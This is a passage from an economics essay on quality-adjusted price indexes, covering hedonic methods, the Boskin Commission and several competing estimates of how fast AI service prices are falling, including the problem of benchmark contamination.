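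Hedonic methods can raise measured inflation as well as lower it, although critics suspected they would always lower it and so inflate real growth. The BLS's hedonic indexes slightly raised measured inflation for video recorders and rent. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the goods with hedonic indexes lowered the 1998 rise in the GDP price index, which was 1.3%, by 0.2 percentage points. Computers alone lowered it by 0.4 points, so the other goods together raised it.

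### How the official index missed the fall in chip prices

Microprocessors are the clearest case of a matched-model index going wrong. Until the early 2000s Intel, the dominant maker, cut the list prices of its old chips as new ones arrived. Every desktop chip it launched in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with only about 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2012. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) shows how this change in pricing affected the producer price index (PPI), which the BLS compiles from the prices that producers receive.

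The researchers collected Intel's price lists, ran a time-dummy regression for each pair of adjacent years, and linked the results. They measured quality with scores from SPEC, a standard set of performance tests. Their preferred index uses only prices from a chip's first year on sale. The table gives average annual price changes.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, test scores, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
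| Hedonic, test scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official PPI | −48% | −26% | −6% |

All four indexes fell quickly while Intel was cutting the prices of old chips. After that, the PPI's decline slowed sharply, although performance was still rising 29% a year and the average list price of newly launched chips was falling 11% a year.

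Byrne and colleagues give two possible reasons to leave out older chips. Intel may have given large customers discounts that its price lists don't show, or the old chips may have sold at list price but in small numbers. Either way, including their list prices would make the fall in prices look too small, as in the worked example.

The choice of characteristics mattered as much as the choice of method. An index that controls for technical features, such as clock speed and the number of cores, also fell more slowly after 2004. Clock speeds stopped rising around then because chips were getting too hot, and Intel improved performance by other means. The index seems to have understated quality gains because it relied on those features. Measuring what a product does for its user directly is safer than controlling for its technical features.

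The BLS has since replaced the matched model for microprocessors with a time-dummy regression that includes a performance score and excludes chips more than 15 months old. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give a real case like the worked example. Intel launched a processor at $182 in 2015 and replaced it in 2017 with a faster one at the same price. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2017, 79 Intel chips stayed on sale and none changed price, so a matched-model index did not change, while hedonic indexes fell 1.7–2.1%.

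### What the index measures

The coefficients in a hedonic regression reflect sellers' costs and the amount of competition as well as buyers' tastes, so they don't measure how much buyers value each feature. Sherwin Rosen showed in 1974 that the price schedule comes from many buyers with different tastes meeting many sellers with different costs. In one of Adams and Sawyer's regressions, the performance score has a negative coefficient because the number of cores and other features already account for most of what buyers pay for. That coefficient would be absurd as an estimate of what buyers want, but it does no harm if the purpose is to predict prices.

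Ariel Pakes (2003) showed that the increase in a hedonic index weighted by last year's purchases is an upper bound on the true increase in a household's cost of living. If the household receives enough money to buy, at this year's prices, products with the same characteristics as the ones it bought last year, it can live at least as well as before, and perhaps better by choosing differently. This bound is generally tighter than the one from a matched-model index, because it includes the products that disappeared. A similar argument using this year's purchases gives a lower bound.

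In the worked example the bounds are a rise of 41% and a fall of 46%. They are far apart because someone who was happy with the $10 model now has to pay $20, while someone who wanted the highest quality gets far more for the money. Ehrlich and colleagues recommend the hedonic Törnqvist index, which lies halfway between the bounds in logs. The cheapening share depends on the price of a given capability, so the index weighted by this year's purchases suits it better, but a large gap between the bounds is a sign that buyers are faring very differently.

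### Objections and replies

#### Missing characteristics

No dataset records everything that buyers care about. If newer televisions have better panels and the data don't include panel quality, the regression will count part of the improvement as a price increase. Timothy Erickson and Pakes proposed a remedy in 2011. A television that sells for $60 more than its size, resolution and brand predict probably has a valuable feature missing from the data, and the premium for that feature tends to shrink as newer sets catch up. Their method regresses the change in price on the recorded characteristics and on this unexplained premium.

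Brown and Smucker applied the Erickson–Pakes method to televisions. From January 2021 to June 2023, the official index fell 15.3%, an ordinary imputation index fell 12.6% and the Erickson–Pakes index fell 19.5%. Ehrlich and colleagues tested the method more directly by leaving memory size out of their regression for memory cards. The omission barely changed the index, but it had a much larger effect on an ordinary regression on price levels.

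The Erickson–Pakes method depends on old products falling in price. Mobile phone plans mostly keep their price until the provider withdraws them, so there are no falling premiums to use in the estimates. From December 2018 to December 2022, the Erickson–Pakes index for these plans fell only 3.1%, while the ordinary imputation index fell 11.6%. The official index rose 4.8%, a gap that Brown and Smucker attribute to differences in samples and weights. They recommend the ordinary imputation index for such services. For microprocessors with fixed prices, the two stages of the Erickson–Pakes method cancel exactly.

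#### Changing values

The value of a characteristic can change quickly, which favours imputation over a time dummy. But imputation needs a separate regression for each period, and these are erratic when there are few products. Adams and Sawyer simulated chip markets and compared each method's results on small samples with the answer from a much larger population. The simple time dummy had the smallest error of the hedonic methods, even when the population answer was calculated with another method. A version with extra terms for new and departing chips was more accurate only with about 500 observations. An analyst with a few dozen products should probably use the time dummy on short windows, and one with thousands should use imputation.

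#### Market power

A price can fall because a seller's profit margin shrinks. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially during the 1990s boom, so part of the fall in price didn't come from cheaper production. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel later warned against inferring the pace of technology from chip prices "even over moderately long periods". The index still correctly measures what buyers save, because a price cut saves them the same amount whether it comes from lower margins or lower costs. It is misleading only as a measure of productivity, so an analyst using it for that purpose should also check sellers' margins.

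#### Value to the buyer

Conversable Economist raises a different concern, that hedonic adjustment tracks improvements in what firms produce without measuring how much buyers value them. Extra speed may be worth little to someone whose computer is already fast enough. A hedonic regression partly addresses this, since a feature nobody would pay for should not raise the price. Dividing the price by a test score doesn't address it, because that treats each additional point as equally valuable.

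### Indexes that use buyers' choices

Another family of indexes needs no data on characteristics. It infers quality from what people buy. If a new product takes a large share of spending at a given price, buyers must think it a good deal. The simplest version, which Robert Feenstra published in 1994, multiplies a matched-model index by:

(λ₂ / λ₁)^(1/(σ − 1))

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of spending in years 1 and 2 that went to products on sale in both years. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between products when relative prices change, and it must be above 1. In the worked example, the quality-2 model had 50% of spending in year 1 and 10% in year 2, so λ₂/λ₁ is 0.2. With σ = 5 the index falls 33%, and with σ = 3 it falls 55%. A lower σ means products are less alike, so a new one benefits buyers more.

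The result of Feenstra's formula therefore depends on an elasticity that is hard to estimate, and on the assumption that it is the same for every pair of products. The formula also assumes that tastes for existing products don't change. Stephen Redding and David Weinstein extended it in 2020 to allow for changing tastes. Ehrlich and colleagues compared this extended index with hedonic ones for electronics, clothing, footwear, coffee makers and food. The hedonic Törnqvist index showed inflation 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points a year below a traditional index, and the extended index showed it 3.2 to 12.4 points below. The extended index also varied greatly with the rule used to decide which products count as continuing. Brown and Smucker report that statistical agencies avoid such methods because they consider assumptions about consumers' preferences too unreliable for official figures.

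Hedonic methods may become easier to apply widely. Ehrlich and colleagues trained neural networks to predict food prices from the abbreviated descriptions in shops' sales records, so analysts don't have to code each product's features by hand.

### What US agencies adjust today

According to Ehrlich and colleagues, hedonic methods cover about 7.5% of the goods in the CPI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists how it treats each category, and last updated the list in August 2025.

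| Treatment in the CPI | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hedonic adjustment when an item changes | Most clothing and footwear, refrigerators, washing machines, televisions, phones, internet access |
| Hedonic imputation | Mobile phone service |
| Adjustment for the cost of improvements | Personal computers, new and used vehicles |
| Adjustment for age and facilities | Rent and its equivalent for homeowners |
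| No listed adjustment | Software, doctors' and hospital services, prescription drugs, college tuition, legal services, tax preparation |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics no longer uses hedonic adjustment for personal computers in the CPI. It values changes in the processor, memory, storage, video card and monitor at the prices of those components. In the PPI, it uses hedonic methods for microprocessors and, starting with the December 2016 data, for broadband internet access. Its 2011 account of the PPI also describes hedonic models for desktops, laptops and servers.

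The Bureau of Economic Analysis takes many of its deflators from these indexes. Moulton (2001), in *The Expanding Role of Hedonic Methods in the Official Statistics*, reported that hedonic deflators covered 18% of final spending in GDP. The bureau's table, *Components of GDP that are deflated with hedonic-type price indexes*, gives 19.5% for 2008. Little of that spending was on high technology. Computers and software made up about a tenth of the total, and buildings and other structures more than a fifth. The 2016 edition of the table also lists educational books.

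## Putting a price index on AI services

The CPI does not list software among the items it adjusts for quality, so an official index of AI services built the same way would be a matched-model index. Zhu finds that between January 2025 and July 2026 a matched-model index of AI prices fell 7% a year, while a hedonic index of the same market fell about 40%. Other researchers, using different methods and periods, put the fall above 90%.

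Nearly all of these estimates use the prices that firms pay to run a model from their own software. AI companies charge for this by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word fragment, and publish their prices in dollars per million tokens. These data exclude consumer subscriptions and AI built into other products.

### A capability scale built from test scores

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Most came from web pages saved by the Internet Archive. Each price blends three parts input (text the user sends) with one part output (text the model returns). All are list prices, so they exclude discounts for large customers.

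A hedonic regression needs a measure of quality, and the obvious one for an AI model is its score on a benchmark, a standard test such as the science exam GPQA Diamond. But no benchmark covers every model, and a test stops separating strong models once they all answer nearly everything correctly. Zhu therefore combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 782 models, using a formula from educational testing:

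logit(s) = a(θ − d) + ε

Here s is the model's score as a proportion, and logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together. The model's capability is θ, the benchmark's difficulty is d, a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and ε is error. To compare models tested on different benchmarks, Zhu used ten benchmarks, called anchors, that both older and newer models had been tested on. Exam boards do the same when pupils sit different papers, by putting some of the same questions on both.

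The next step was a time-dummy regression of log price on θ, run on 13-month rolling windows. Comparisons between versions of the index use 496 models. The matched-model index fell about 7% a year (0.07 in logs), and the hedonic index fell about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89 in logs).

The regression also shows where the fall came from:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

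where β is the extra log price that goes with one more unit of capability. The average log price of the models on sale actually rose 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by about one standard deviation a year, and at the prices then on offer that gain was worth 0.58. The index therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51. Buyers got better models for slightly more money, while the prices of models already on sale fell only slowly.

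The fall came in steps because new models caused it, and half of it occurred in February and September 2025. The main new models in February were DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's o3-mini. In September they were OpenAI's small GPT-5 models. In the three months when the index moved most, models already on sale changed the log index by at most 0.002.

From January to July 2026 the index rose by a total of 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. An analyst who used only those seven months would put AI below any cutoff, which is another reason to prefer a longer window.

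The paper's first version gave a faster fall, 0.73 a year, because it included August 2026. Zhu took that month's prices from live web pages instead of the archive, and most of the listings changed when the source did. The median price change was zero among the 203 models priced in both July and August. The current version ends in July.

### When test questions leak

Companies train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and that text can include benchmark questions. A model that has seen the questions scores higher than its ability warrants. Researchers call this contamination.

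Zhu tested for contamination by checking whether models from different years scored differently on an anchor benchmark when their overall capability was the same. They did on six of the nine anchors the test could cover. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years. A more direct test would compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but this was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, which are older than almost every model in the data.

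Dropping the six suspect anchors and rebuilding the scale barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But when Zhu took each capability estimate at face value, the rebuilt scale reduced the price index's annual fall from 0.89 to 0.38.

The index depends on the distances between models' capability scores, so it can change even when their ranking doesn't. Suppose two old models have capabilities of 1 and 2 and cost $1 and $2, and a new model with a capability of 3 costs $2. Each unit of capability doubles the price, so the new model would have cost $4 on the old price schedule, and the quality-adjusted price has halved. Now suppose a rebuilt scale puts the old models at 1 and 3 and the new one at 4. The order is the same, and the new model is still one unit ahead of the best old one. But the price now doubles every two units, so the new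 model would have cost $2.83, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen 29%.

Zhu's data changed in much the same way. Without the six anchors, average capability rose about as much as before, but the log price attached to one standard deviation of capability fell from 1.00 to 0.48.

The result also depends on how the analyst handles uncertainty in the capability estimates. Noise in these estimates weakens the measured link between price and capability, so the regression undervalues each improvement. Zhu decided before the estimation to make 20 random draws around each model's estimate. This method adds noise and gives the slowest fall in the price index when all ten anchors are in the scale. The alternatives are to pull uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered in the same month, or to treat every estimate as exact.

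| Treatment of capability estimates | All ten anchors | Six suspect anchors dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | −0.51 (40%) | −0.34 (29%) |
| Pulled towards the average | −0.75 (53%) | −0.35 (30%) |
| Taken as exact | −0.89 (59%) | −0.38 (32%) |

The figures are annual changes in logs, with the percentage fall in brackets. Zhu says the data can't show which treatment is right. The lower column isn't necessarily better, since Zhu's own test determined which anchors to drop, and two of the column's three intervals include zero. All six estimates are at least four times the matched-model figure.

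### Tokens and finished tasks

Customers use AI services to get a working program or an answered question, and models differ in how many tokens they use to produce one. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and the customer pays for those steps. If new models cost less per token but use more tokens per task, an index of token prices overstates how much customers save.

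The price per token can also rise while the cost of getting the same result falls. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of the problems right. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell to about a third in eight months, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much.

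Zhu also built an index of the price per completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. One version of the index rises 0.31 a year in logs, another rises 0.79 and a third falls 0.48, and every interval includes zero. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu reported a per-task finding in the first version of the paper but withdrew it in the current one. A usable index would need monthly token counts.

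### The cheapest way to reach a score

Most other studies track the lowest cost of getting a given result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines this as the smallest expenditure with which a model reaches a target score, so it is finite only for models that can reach that score.

Epoch AI's latest estimate uses this approach. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could reach 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The full study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), finds that costs have fallen at that rate since 2023.

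How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how long ago models first reached a given score. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The cost of matching a score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

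Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) gave a much wider range, which Zhu summarises as a price fall of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen. That estimate used the price per token and, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, covered April 2023 to March 2025.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year (80–90%) between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, then regressed the log of that cost on the score and the date. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. They say they found a slower fall than Epoch AI did in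 2025 because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, left out the first years of the market, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better technology from that of fiercer competition. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for download, so anyone can run it and its price should stay close to the cost of computing. When they removed the fall in hardware prices from the price trend for such models, a threefold improvement a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms.

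### Korinek and McKelvey's deflator

Korinek and McKelvey wanted a deflator for the whole AI industry. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use many companies' models, with the models sorted into tiers by benchmark performance. The data include the lowest price of input tokens in each tier. They linked the monthly price changes with a Fisher index, and added each new tier only from the month after it appeared so that its arrival didn't distort the index.

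The resulting index fell 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality as the year before. But responses to benchmark questions had also been growing about 2.2 times longer each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about a 16-fold annual fall in price, or 94%. This correction may be too large or too small because it uses the general trend in response length rather than the trend within each tier. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens needed for a given score fell.

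To estimate output, they started with the electricity that US data centres use, worked out how many hours of chip time it represents, and priced those hours at rental rates. This put spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They assumed that half the computing went to running models and half to research and training. Spending on running models grew 2.45-fold in 2024, and each dollar bought 16 times as much, so output grew about 39-fold. Training output, which they deflated with an estimate of algorithmic progress, grew nearly ninefold. The average of the two is about 24-fold, or growth of 2,290%. The growth estimate for 2025 is 2,271%.

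These totals are sensitive to the formula. Averaging growth rates using the starting year's spending shares as weights relies on old prices, which made fixed-weight measures of US growth too high in the 1990s. A Fisher index of the same two components would give growth of roughly 1,750%. The method also combines spending estimated from producers' costs with prices that customers pay, so it works only if profit margins hold steady. Korinek and McKelvey say that they have limited information about those margins and that the equal split between running and training models is based on anecdotal evidence.

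### Why the estimates disagree

Zhu reports that the OECD's quality-adjusted index of AI model prices fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year. The index covers text models and several other kinds of AI, weighted by an assumed pattern of demand.

| Estimate | Period | Price followed | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | Each model's own list price | 7% |
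| Zhu, hedonic | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | Average list price at constant capability | 40% (range 29–59%) |
| OECD | Mar 2023–Jan 2025 | Weighted average across kinds of AI | 58% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | Lowest cost of a benchmark score | 80–90% |
| Roodman and Bye | Since 2023 | Lowest cost of a benchmark score | 92% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 2023–2025 | Lowest token price in each tier, corrected for length | 94% |
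| Adamczewski | Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | Lowest token price for a benchmark score | 89–99.9% |

The studies that follow the cheapest model all find price falls of at least 80%, and those that average over the market find smaller ones. Prices differ widely between models of similar capability, so the lowest price can fall a lot while the typical price barely changes. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that weren't the best value for their score, the price decline they measured was almost halved.

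This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell 37% a year, and among those above that month's 75th percentile it fell 57%. Both declines are faster than the matched-model index shows and far slower than Epoch AI's figure.

Part of the remainder comes from the choice of quality level. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. A study that tracks recently reached scores will therefore find that costs fall much faster than one that tracks scores models reached long ago. A price index has to average across quality levels, ideally weighting each level by what people spend on it.

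Weights matter for the same reason. Zhu had no spending data for the full period, so a model with no customers counts as much as a popular one. The prices of old models change little, like those of Intel's chips after the mid-2000s, and including them may make the average fall more slowly. Zhu had 2025 usage data for 56 models. The hedonic index for this group fell 86% a year without weights and 95% with them, close to Korinek and McKelvey's 94%. These data cover one marketplace in one year, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

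The effect of the period studied is harder to assess. Estimates that begin in 2023 include the market's early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, but extending Zhu's data back to February 2024 slows the hedonic decline. Zhu also finds no decline in early 2026, while Epoch AI's study shows the cost of a given score still falling rapidly. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, too few to settle the question.

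### Whether AI passes the cutoff

If the cutoff is a price fall of 20% a year, AI services count towards the cheapening share on Zhu's hedonic index but not on the matched-model index. Both methods have official precedent, since the BLS uses matched models for software and a time-dummy regression for microprocessors. Without the suspect anchors, the central hedonic estimates of 29–32% still exceed the cutoff.

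With a cutoff of 10%, whether AI passes can depend on wage growth, because the cheapening share measures prices relative to wages. If wages rise 3%, the matched-model fall of 7% is a fall of just under 10% relative to wages, and AI misses the cutoff. If wages rise 4%, the relative fall is just over 10%, and AI passes. Analysts who report the share at 10% should say which index and wage series they used.

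The choice of index has a limited effect on the cheapening share, because a good counts the same however far its price falls past the cutoff. Suppose AI services are 1% of spending. The choice then moves the share by at most one percentage point. Measured real growth varies far more with the index. The deflator alone adds about 0.07 points to growth with matched models, 0.5 points with Zhu's hedonic index and 2.8 points with Korinek and McKelvey's. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that their adjustment could have added up to 4 points to US growth in 2025 if all of the improvement had passed straight into final output, which they call an upper bound.

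The spending share also leaves out free services. Companies offer many consumers a chatbot at no charge, and a service with no spending has no weight in the share, however much it improves.

### What a better score is worth

Conversable Economist's objection that buyers may not value extra quality also applies to AI. A 2,000% increase in quality-adjusted output need not mean that users get 2,000% more value.

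The objection is strong against the output figures but weaker against the prices. Someone who is content with last year's best model and can now get equal results for a tenth of the cost saves 90%, whether or not a better model would be of use to them. The analysis becomes doubtful only when the analyst converts the fall in the cost of a fixed score into a quantity and assumes that a market buying 16 times as much AI per dollar gets 16 times the benefit.

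A hedonic index also partly accounts for declining value, because the premium buyers pay for extra capability can shrink, as it did in Zhu's data. If the capability estimates are treated as exact, one extra standard deviation of capability was associated with a log price 1.24 higher in the first 13-month window and 0.63 higher in the last. Buyers may have come to care less about the extra capability, or competition may have reduced the premium. Either way, later improvements count for less in the index.

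A price index built on benchmarks cannot correct for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 trial of six models on real tasks from the group's own work. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two that top its benchmark index. Two models with the same score may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do for a customer. Token prices also leave out some of the costs of completing work, such as retries and the time a person spends checking the result.

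Korinek and McKelvey reply to such doubts that growth would still be extraordinary if they had somewhat overstated the improvement. The same reasoning applies to the cutoff. AI would miss a 20% cutoff in money terms only if more than nine-tenths of the log fall in price they measured were spurious. On Zhu's main estimate, AI would miss it if a little over half of the log fall were spurious.

Low prices may also partly reflect subsidies from investors, since AI companies lose money. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that the companies earn positive but modest gross margins on running their models, which suggests that prices cover the cost of serving customers, though they may not cover the cost of developing the next model. If investors became less willing to fund losses, prices could rise even if the technology had not gotten worse.

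### Dearer flagships

The best models have become more expensive to use even as the price of reaching a given score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run one version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress over time is associated with higher spending per question.

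PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes the same split in list prices. Prices of cheap and mid-range models keep falling, while flagship prices hold steady or fall more slowly. One OpenAI announcement widened the price ratio between the company's most expensive and cheapest models from 5:1 to 25:1. Costs have fallen sharply for a firm that uses AI to sort emails, while a firm that always buys the newest flagship may be paying more each year.

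How far progress depends on this extra spending is disputed. A LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, measures the longest task that models can complete at least half the time while costing no more than a set fraction of a human's pay. Its author argues that progress is just as fast with caps from a quarter down to one thirty-second of the human cost. Task length is a different measure from exam scores, and an agent that works for hours may use tokens differently from one that answers a question.

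Zhu's price series ends in August 2026, before that autumn's flagship releases, and it is hard to predict how a more expensive flagship would affect a hedonic index. Suppose a new model costs twice as much as the previous best and is one standard deviation more capable. In Zhu's main estimate, that much extra capability typically adds 0.56 to the log price. The model should then cost 1.75 times as much, so its quality-adjusted price has risen 14%. When Zhu treats the capability estimates as exact, it typically adds 1.00. The model should then cost 2.7 times as much, so its quality-adjusted price has fallen 26%.

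## Errors in the price statistics for the rest of the economy

AI services are a small part of spending, so most of the cheapening share depends on official price indexes for everything else, and those indexes contain errors. An error changes the share only if it puts a good on the wrong side of the cutoff, so a small error can matter more than a large one.

Suppose official indexes overstate the yearly price growth of every good by b percentage points. A good then passes an official cutoff of c only if its true price falls by more than c + b, so:

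official S(c) = true S(c + b)

If the price changes in the five-sector example are true and b is 1.1 points, the price of household goods falls 4%, but official figures show a fall of 2.9%, which misses a 3% cutoff. The official share is then 20%, while the true share is 40%. At a 10% cutoff the error doesn't change the share, because official figures still show a 10.9% fall for electronics. If the error were the same for every good, an analyst could correct it by lowering the cutoff by b. In practice the error differs a great deal between goods, and for some it has the opposite sign.

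### The Boskin Commission

The figure of 1.1 points comes from the Boskin Commission, five economists whom the US Senate Finance Committee appointed in 1995 to study the CPI. Its report, *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), estimated that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by that much each year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It attributed 0.6 points to new products and better quality, 0.1 to shoppers' moves to discount stores, and 0.4 to fixed weights, which ignore the way people switch to whatever has become relatively cheaper. Switching within categories, such as between kinds of apple, accounted for 0.25 of the 0.4 points, and switching between categories for the other 0.15. That 0.15 can't put any category on the wrong side of a cutoff, because the error arises only when the BLS combines the categories.

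The commission had no money for new research. It divided the CPI into 27 categories, estimated the quality error in each from existing studies, and used its judgment where no studies existed. For most food, it assumed that the variety in a modern supermarket was worth an extra 10% to shoppers compared with 30 years earlier, which comes to 0.3 percentage points a year. The table shows some of the results.

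| Category | Weight in the CPI, December 1995 | Estimated overstatement from quality and new products, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Appliances and electronics | 0.8% | 5.6 |
| Doctors' and hospital services | 5.7% | 3.0 |
| Prescription drugs | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Used cars | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| New vehicles | 5.0% | 0.6 |
| Housing | 28.3% | 0.25 |

The first two rows make up 6.5% of the index, and no other category has an estimated error above 2 points. On these figures, a good in the remaining 93.5% could wrongly miss a 10% cutoff only if its official price was already falling by at least 8% a year relative to wages, and few goods are that close. A 3% cutoff is much more vulnerable to these errors because it is close to the ordinary rate of improvement.

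The CPI's weights understate medical care's share of consumption because they include only what consumers pay themselves. When the commission also counted what employers, insurers and government pay, the share was 16% instead of 7.4%.

BLS economists objected that the commission had generalised too freely from one product to another and had paid too little attention to declines in quality. Gordon (2006), a member of the commission, defended the method in *The Boskin Commission Report*, arguing that assuming zero error wherever nobody has done a study is also a guess, and a worse one. The dispute matters less for the cheapening share than for the cost of living, because most of the guesses concern food, furniture and other goods far from any high cutoff. The electronics figure is better supported, because it is based on Gordon's own comparisons of individual models over several decades.

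Gordon also revised the estimate, lowering the quality error from 0.6 to 0.4 points because his later research on clothing and rents showed that the CPI had understated their inflation for much of the twentieth century. But a chain-weighted version of the CPI, available from 2000, showed that the commission had greatly underestimated the error from fixed weights. Gordon concluded that the total error for 1995–96 should have been 1.2 to 1.3 points, and that improvements at the BLS had since reduced it to about 0.8, or at least 1.0 after allowing for new products and longer lives. *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity* (Moulton 2018) puts the CPI's error at 0.85 points. Money and Banking's *Inflation and Price Measurement* (2018) gives the same figure, and about 0.5 for the price index of consumer spending in the national accounts.

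An official index can also err in the other direction and raise the cheapening share. Clothing is an example. Suppose a shop marks a $20 shirt down to $12 at the end of the season and replaces it with a new style at $20. If the statistician records the markdown but treats the new shirt as a different product, the return to $20 doesn't count as a price increase. The index falls 40% and never recovers, although a new shirt still costs $20. The commission estimated that errors of this kind made the CPI for clothing rise 0.95 percentage points a year too slowly from 1965 to 1985, before the BLS changed its method.

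### Light, mobile phones and new restaurants

Some studies of single products have found much larger errors than the commission's average. In the most famous, *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), the Yale economist William Nordhaus measured the price of light itself instead of the prices of candles, lamps and electricity. He found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century.

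Spread over almost two centuries, that enormous error comes to less than 4% a year. Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now* gives Nordhaus's estimates of the working time needed to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, a lumen being a unit of brightness. It was 5.4 hours in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992. Relative to wages, light therefore got about 3% cheaper a year in the nineteenth century and 7.8% cheaper a year in the twentieth. (The 1992 figure is for compact fluorescent bulbs. With ordinary bulbs, which gave about a fifth as much light per watt, the twentieth-century fall is closer to 6% a year.)

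The true price of light fell by an average of 5.4% a year over the whole period, while a traditional index would have shown a fall of about 2%. The traditional index would therefore wrongly exclude light at a 5% cutoff. The error makes no difference at a 10% cutoff, because the price fell more slowly than that even on Nordhaus's figures. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes an estimate by Jeff Tsao, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, that the world has spent a steady 0.72% of GDP on light for 300 years, so wrongly excluding light would lower the cheapening share by only 0.72 points.

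Mobile phones went on sale in the United States in 1983 but did not enter the CPI until 1998, when Americans had about 55 million of them. The economist Jerry Hausman built the missing price index by surveying mobile companies in the 30 largest metropolitan areas. According to NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward*, the official index for telecommunications had risen 1.02% a year since 1988, while Hausman's corrected index had fallen 1.28% a year, a gap of 2.3 points. Hausman later put the gap at between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Even the 2.3-point correction leaves telecommunications as a whole far from a 10% cutoff.

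The delay causes a larger error when mobile phones are a category of their own. Gordon notes that video recorders, mobile phones and other products entered the CPI a decade or more after they had spread through the market, and after their prices had fallen by 80% or more. A fall of 80% over ten years is 15% a year, so such a product would pass a 10% cutoff for the whole decade it had no official index. Its weight can also lag after it enters. In December 1999 mobile service made up 0.05% of the CPI, against more than 2% for local and long-distance calls on ordinary telephones. Late entry lowers the cheapening share by leaving out new technologies that the share is supposed to detect.

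A similar error arises when a new producer replaces an old one. If a restaurant closes and a better one opens, the BLS typically makes the matched-model assumption that quality-adjusted prices changed at the same rate as prices at the restaurants that stayed open. But a restaurant that drives out another usually offers better value, and the index leaves out that gain.

Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud, Timo Boppart and colleagues estimated this missing growth in 2019 from US census records of business establishments. Like Feenstra, they inferred the unmeasured gain from the market share that surviving producers lost:

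missing growth = ln(survivors' old share / survivors' new share) / (σ − 1)

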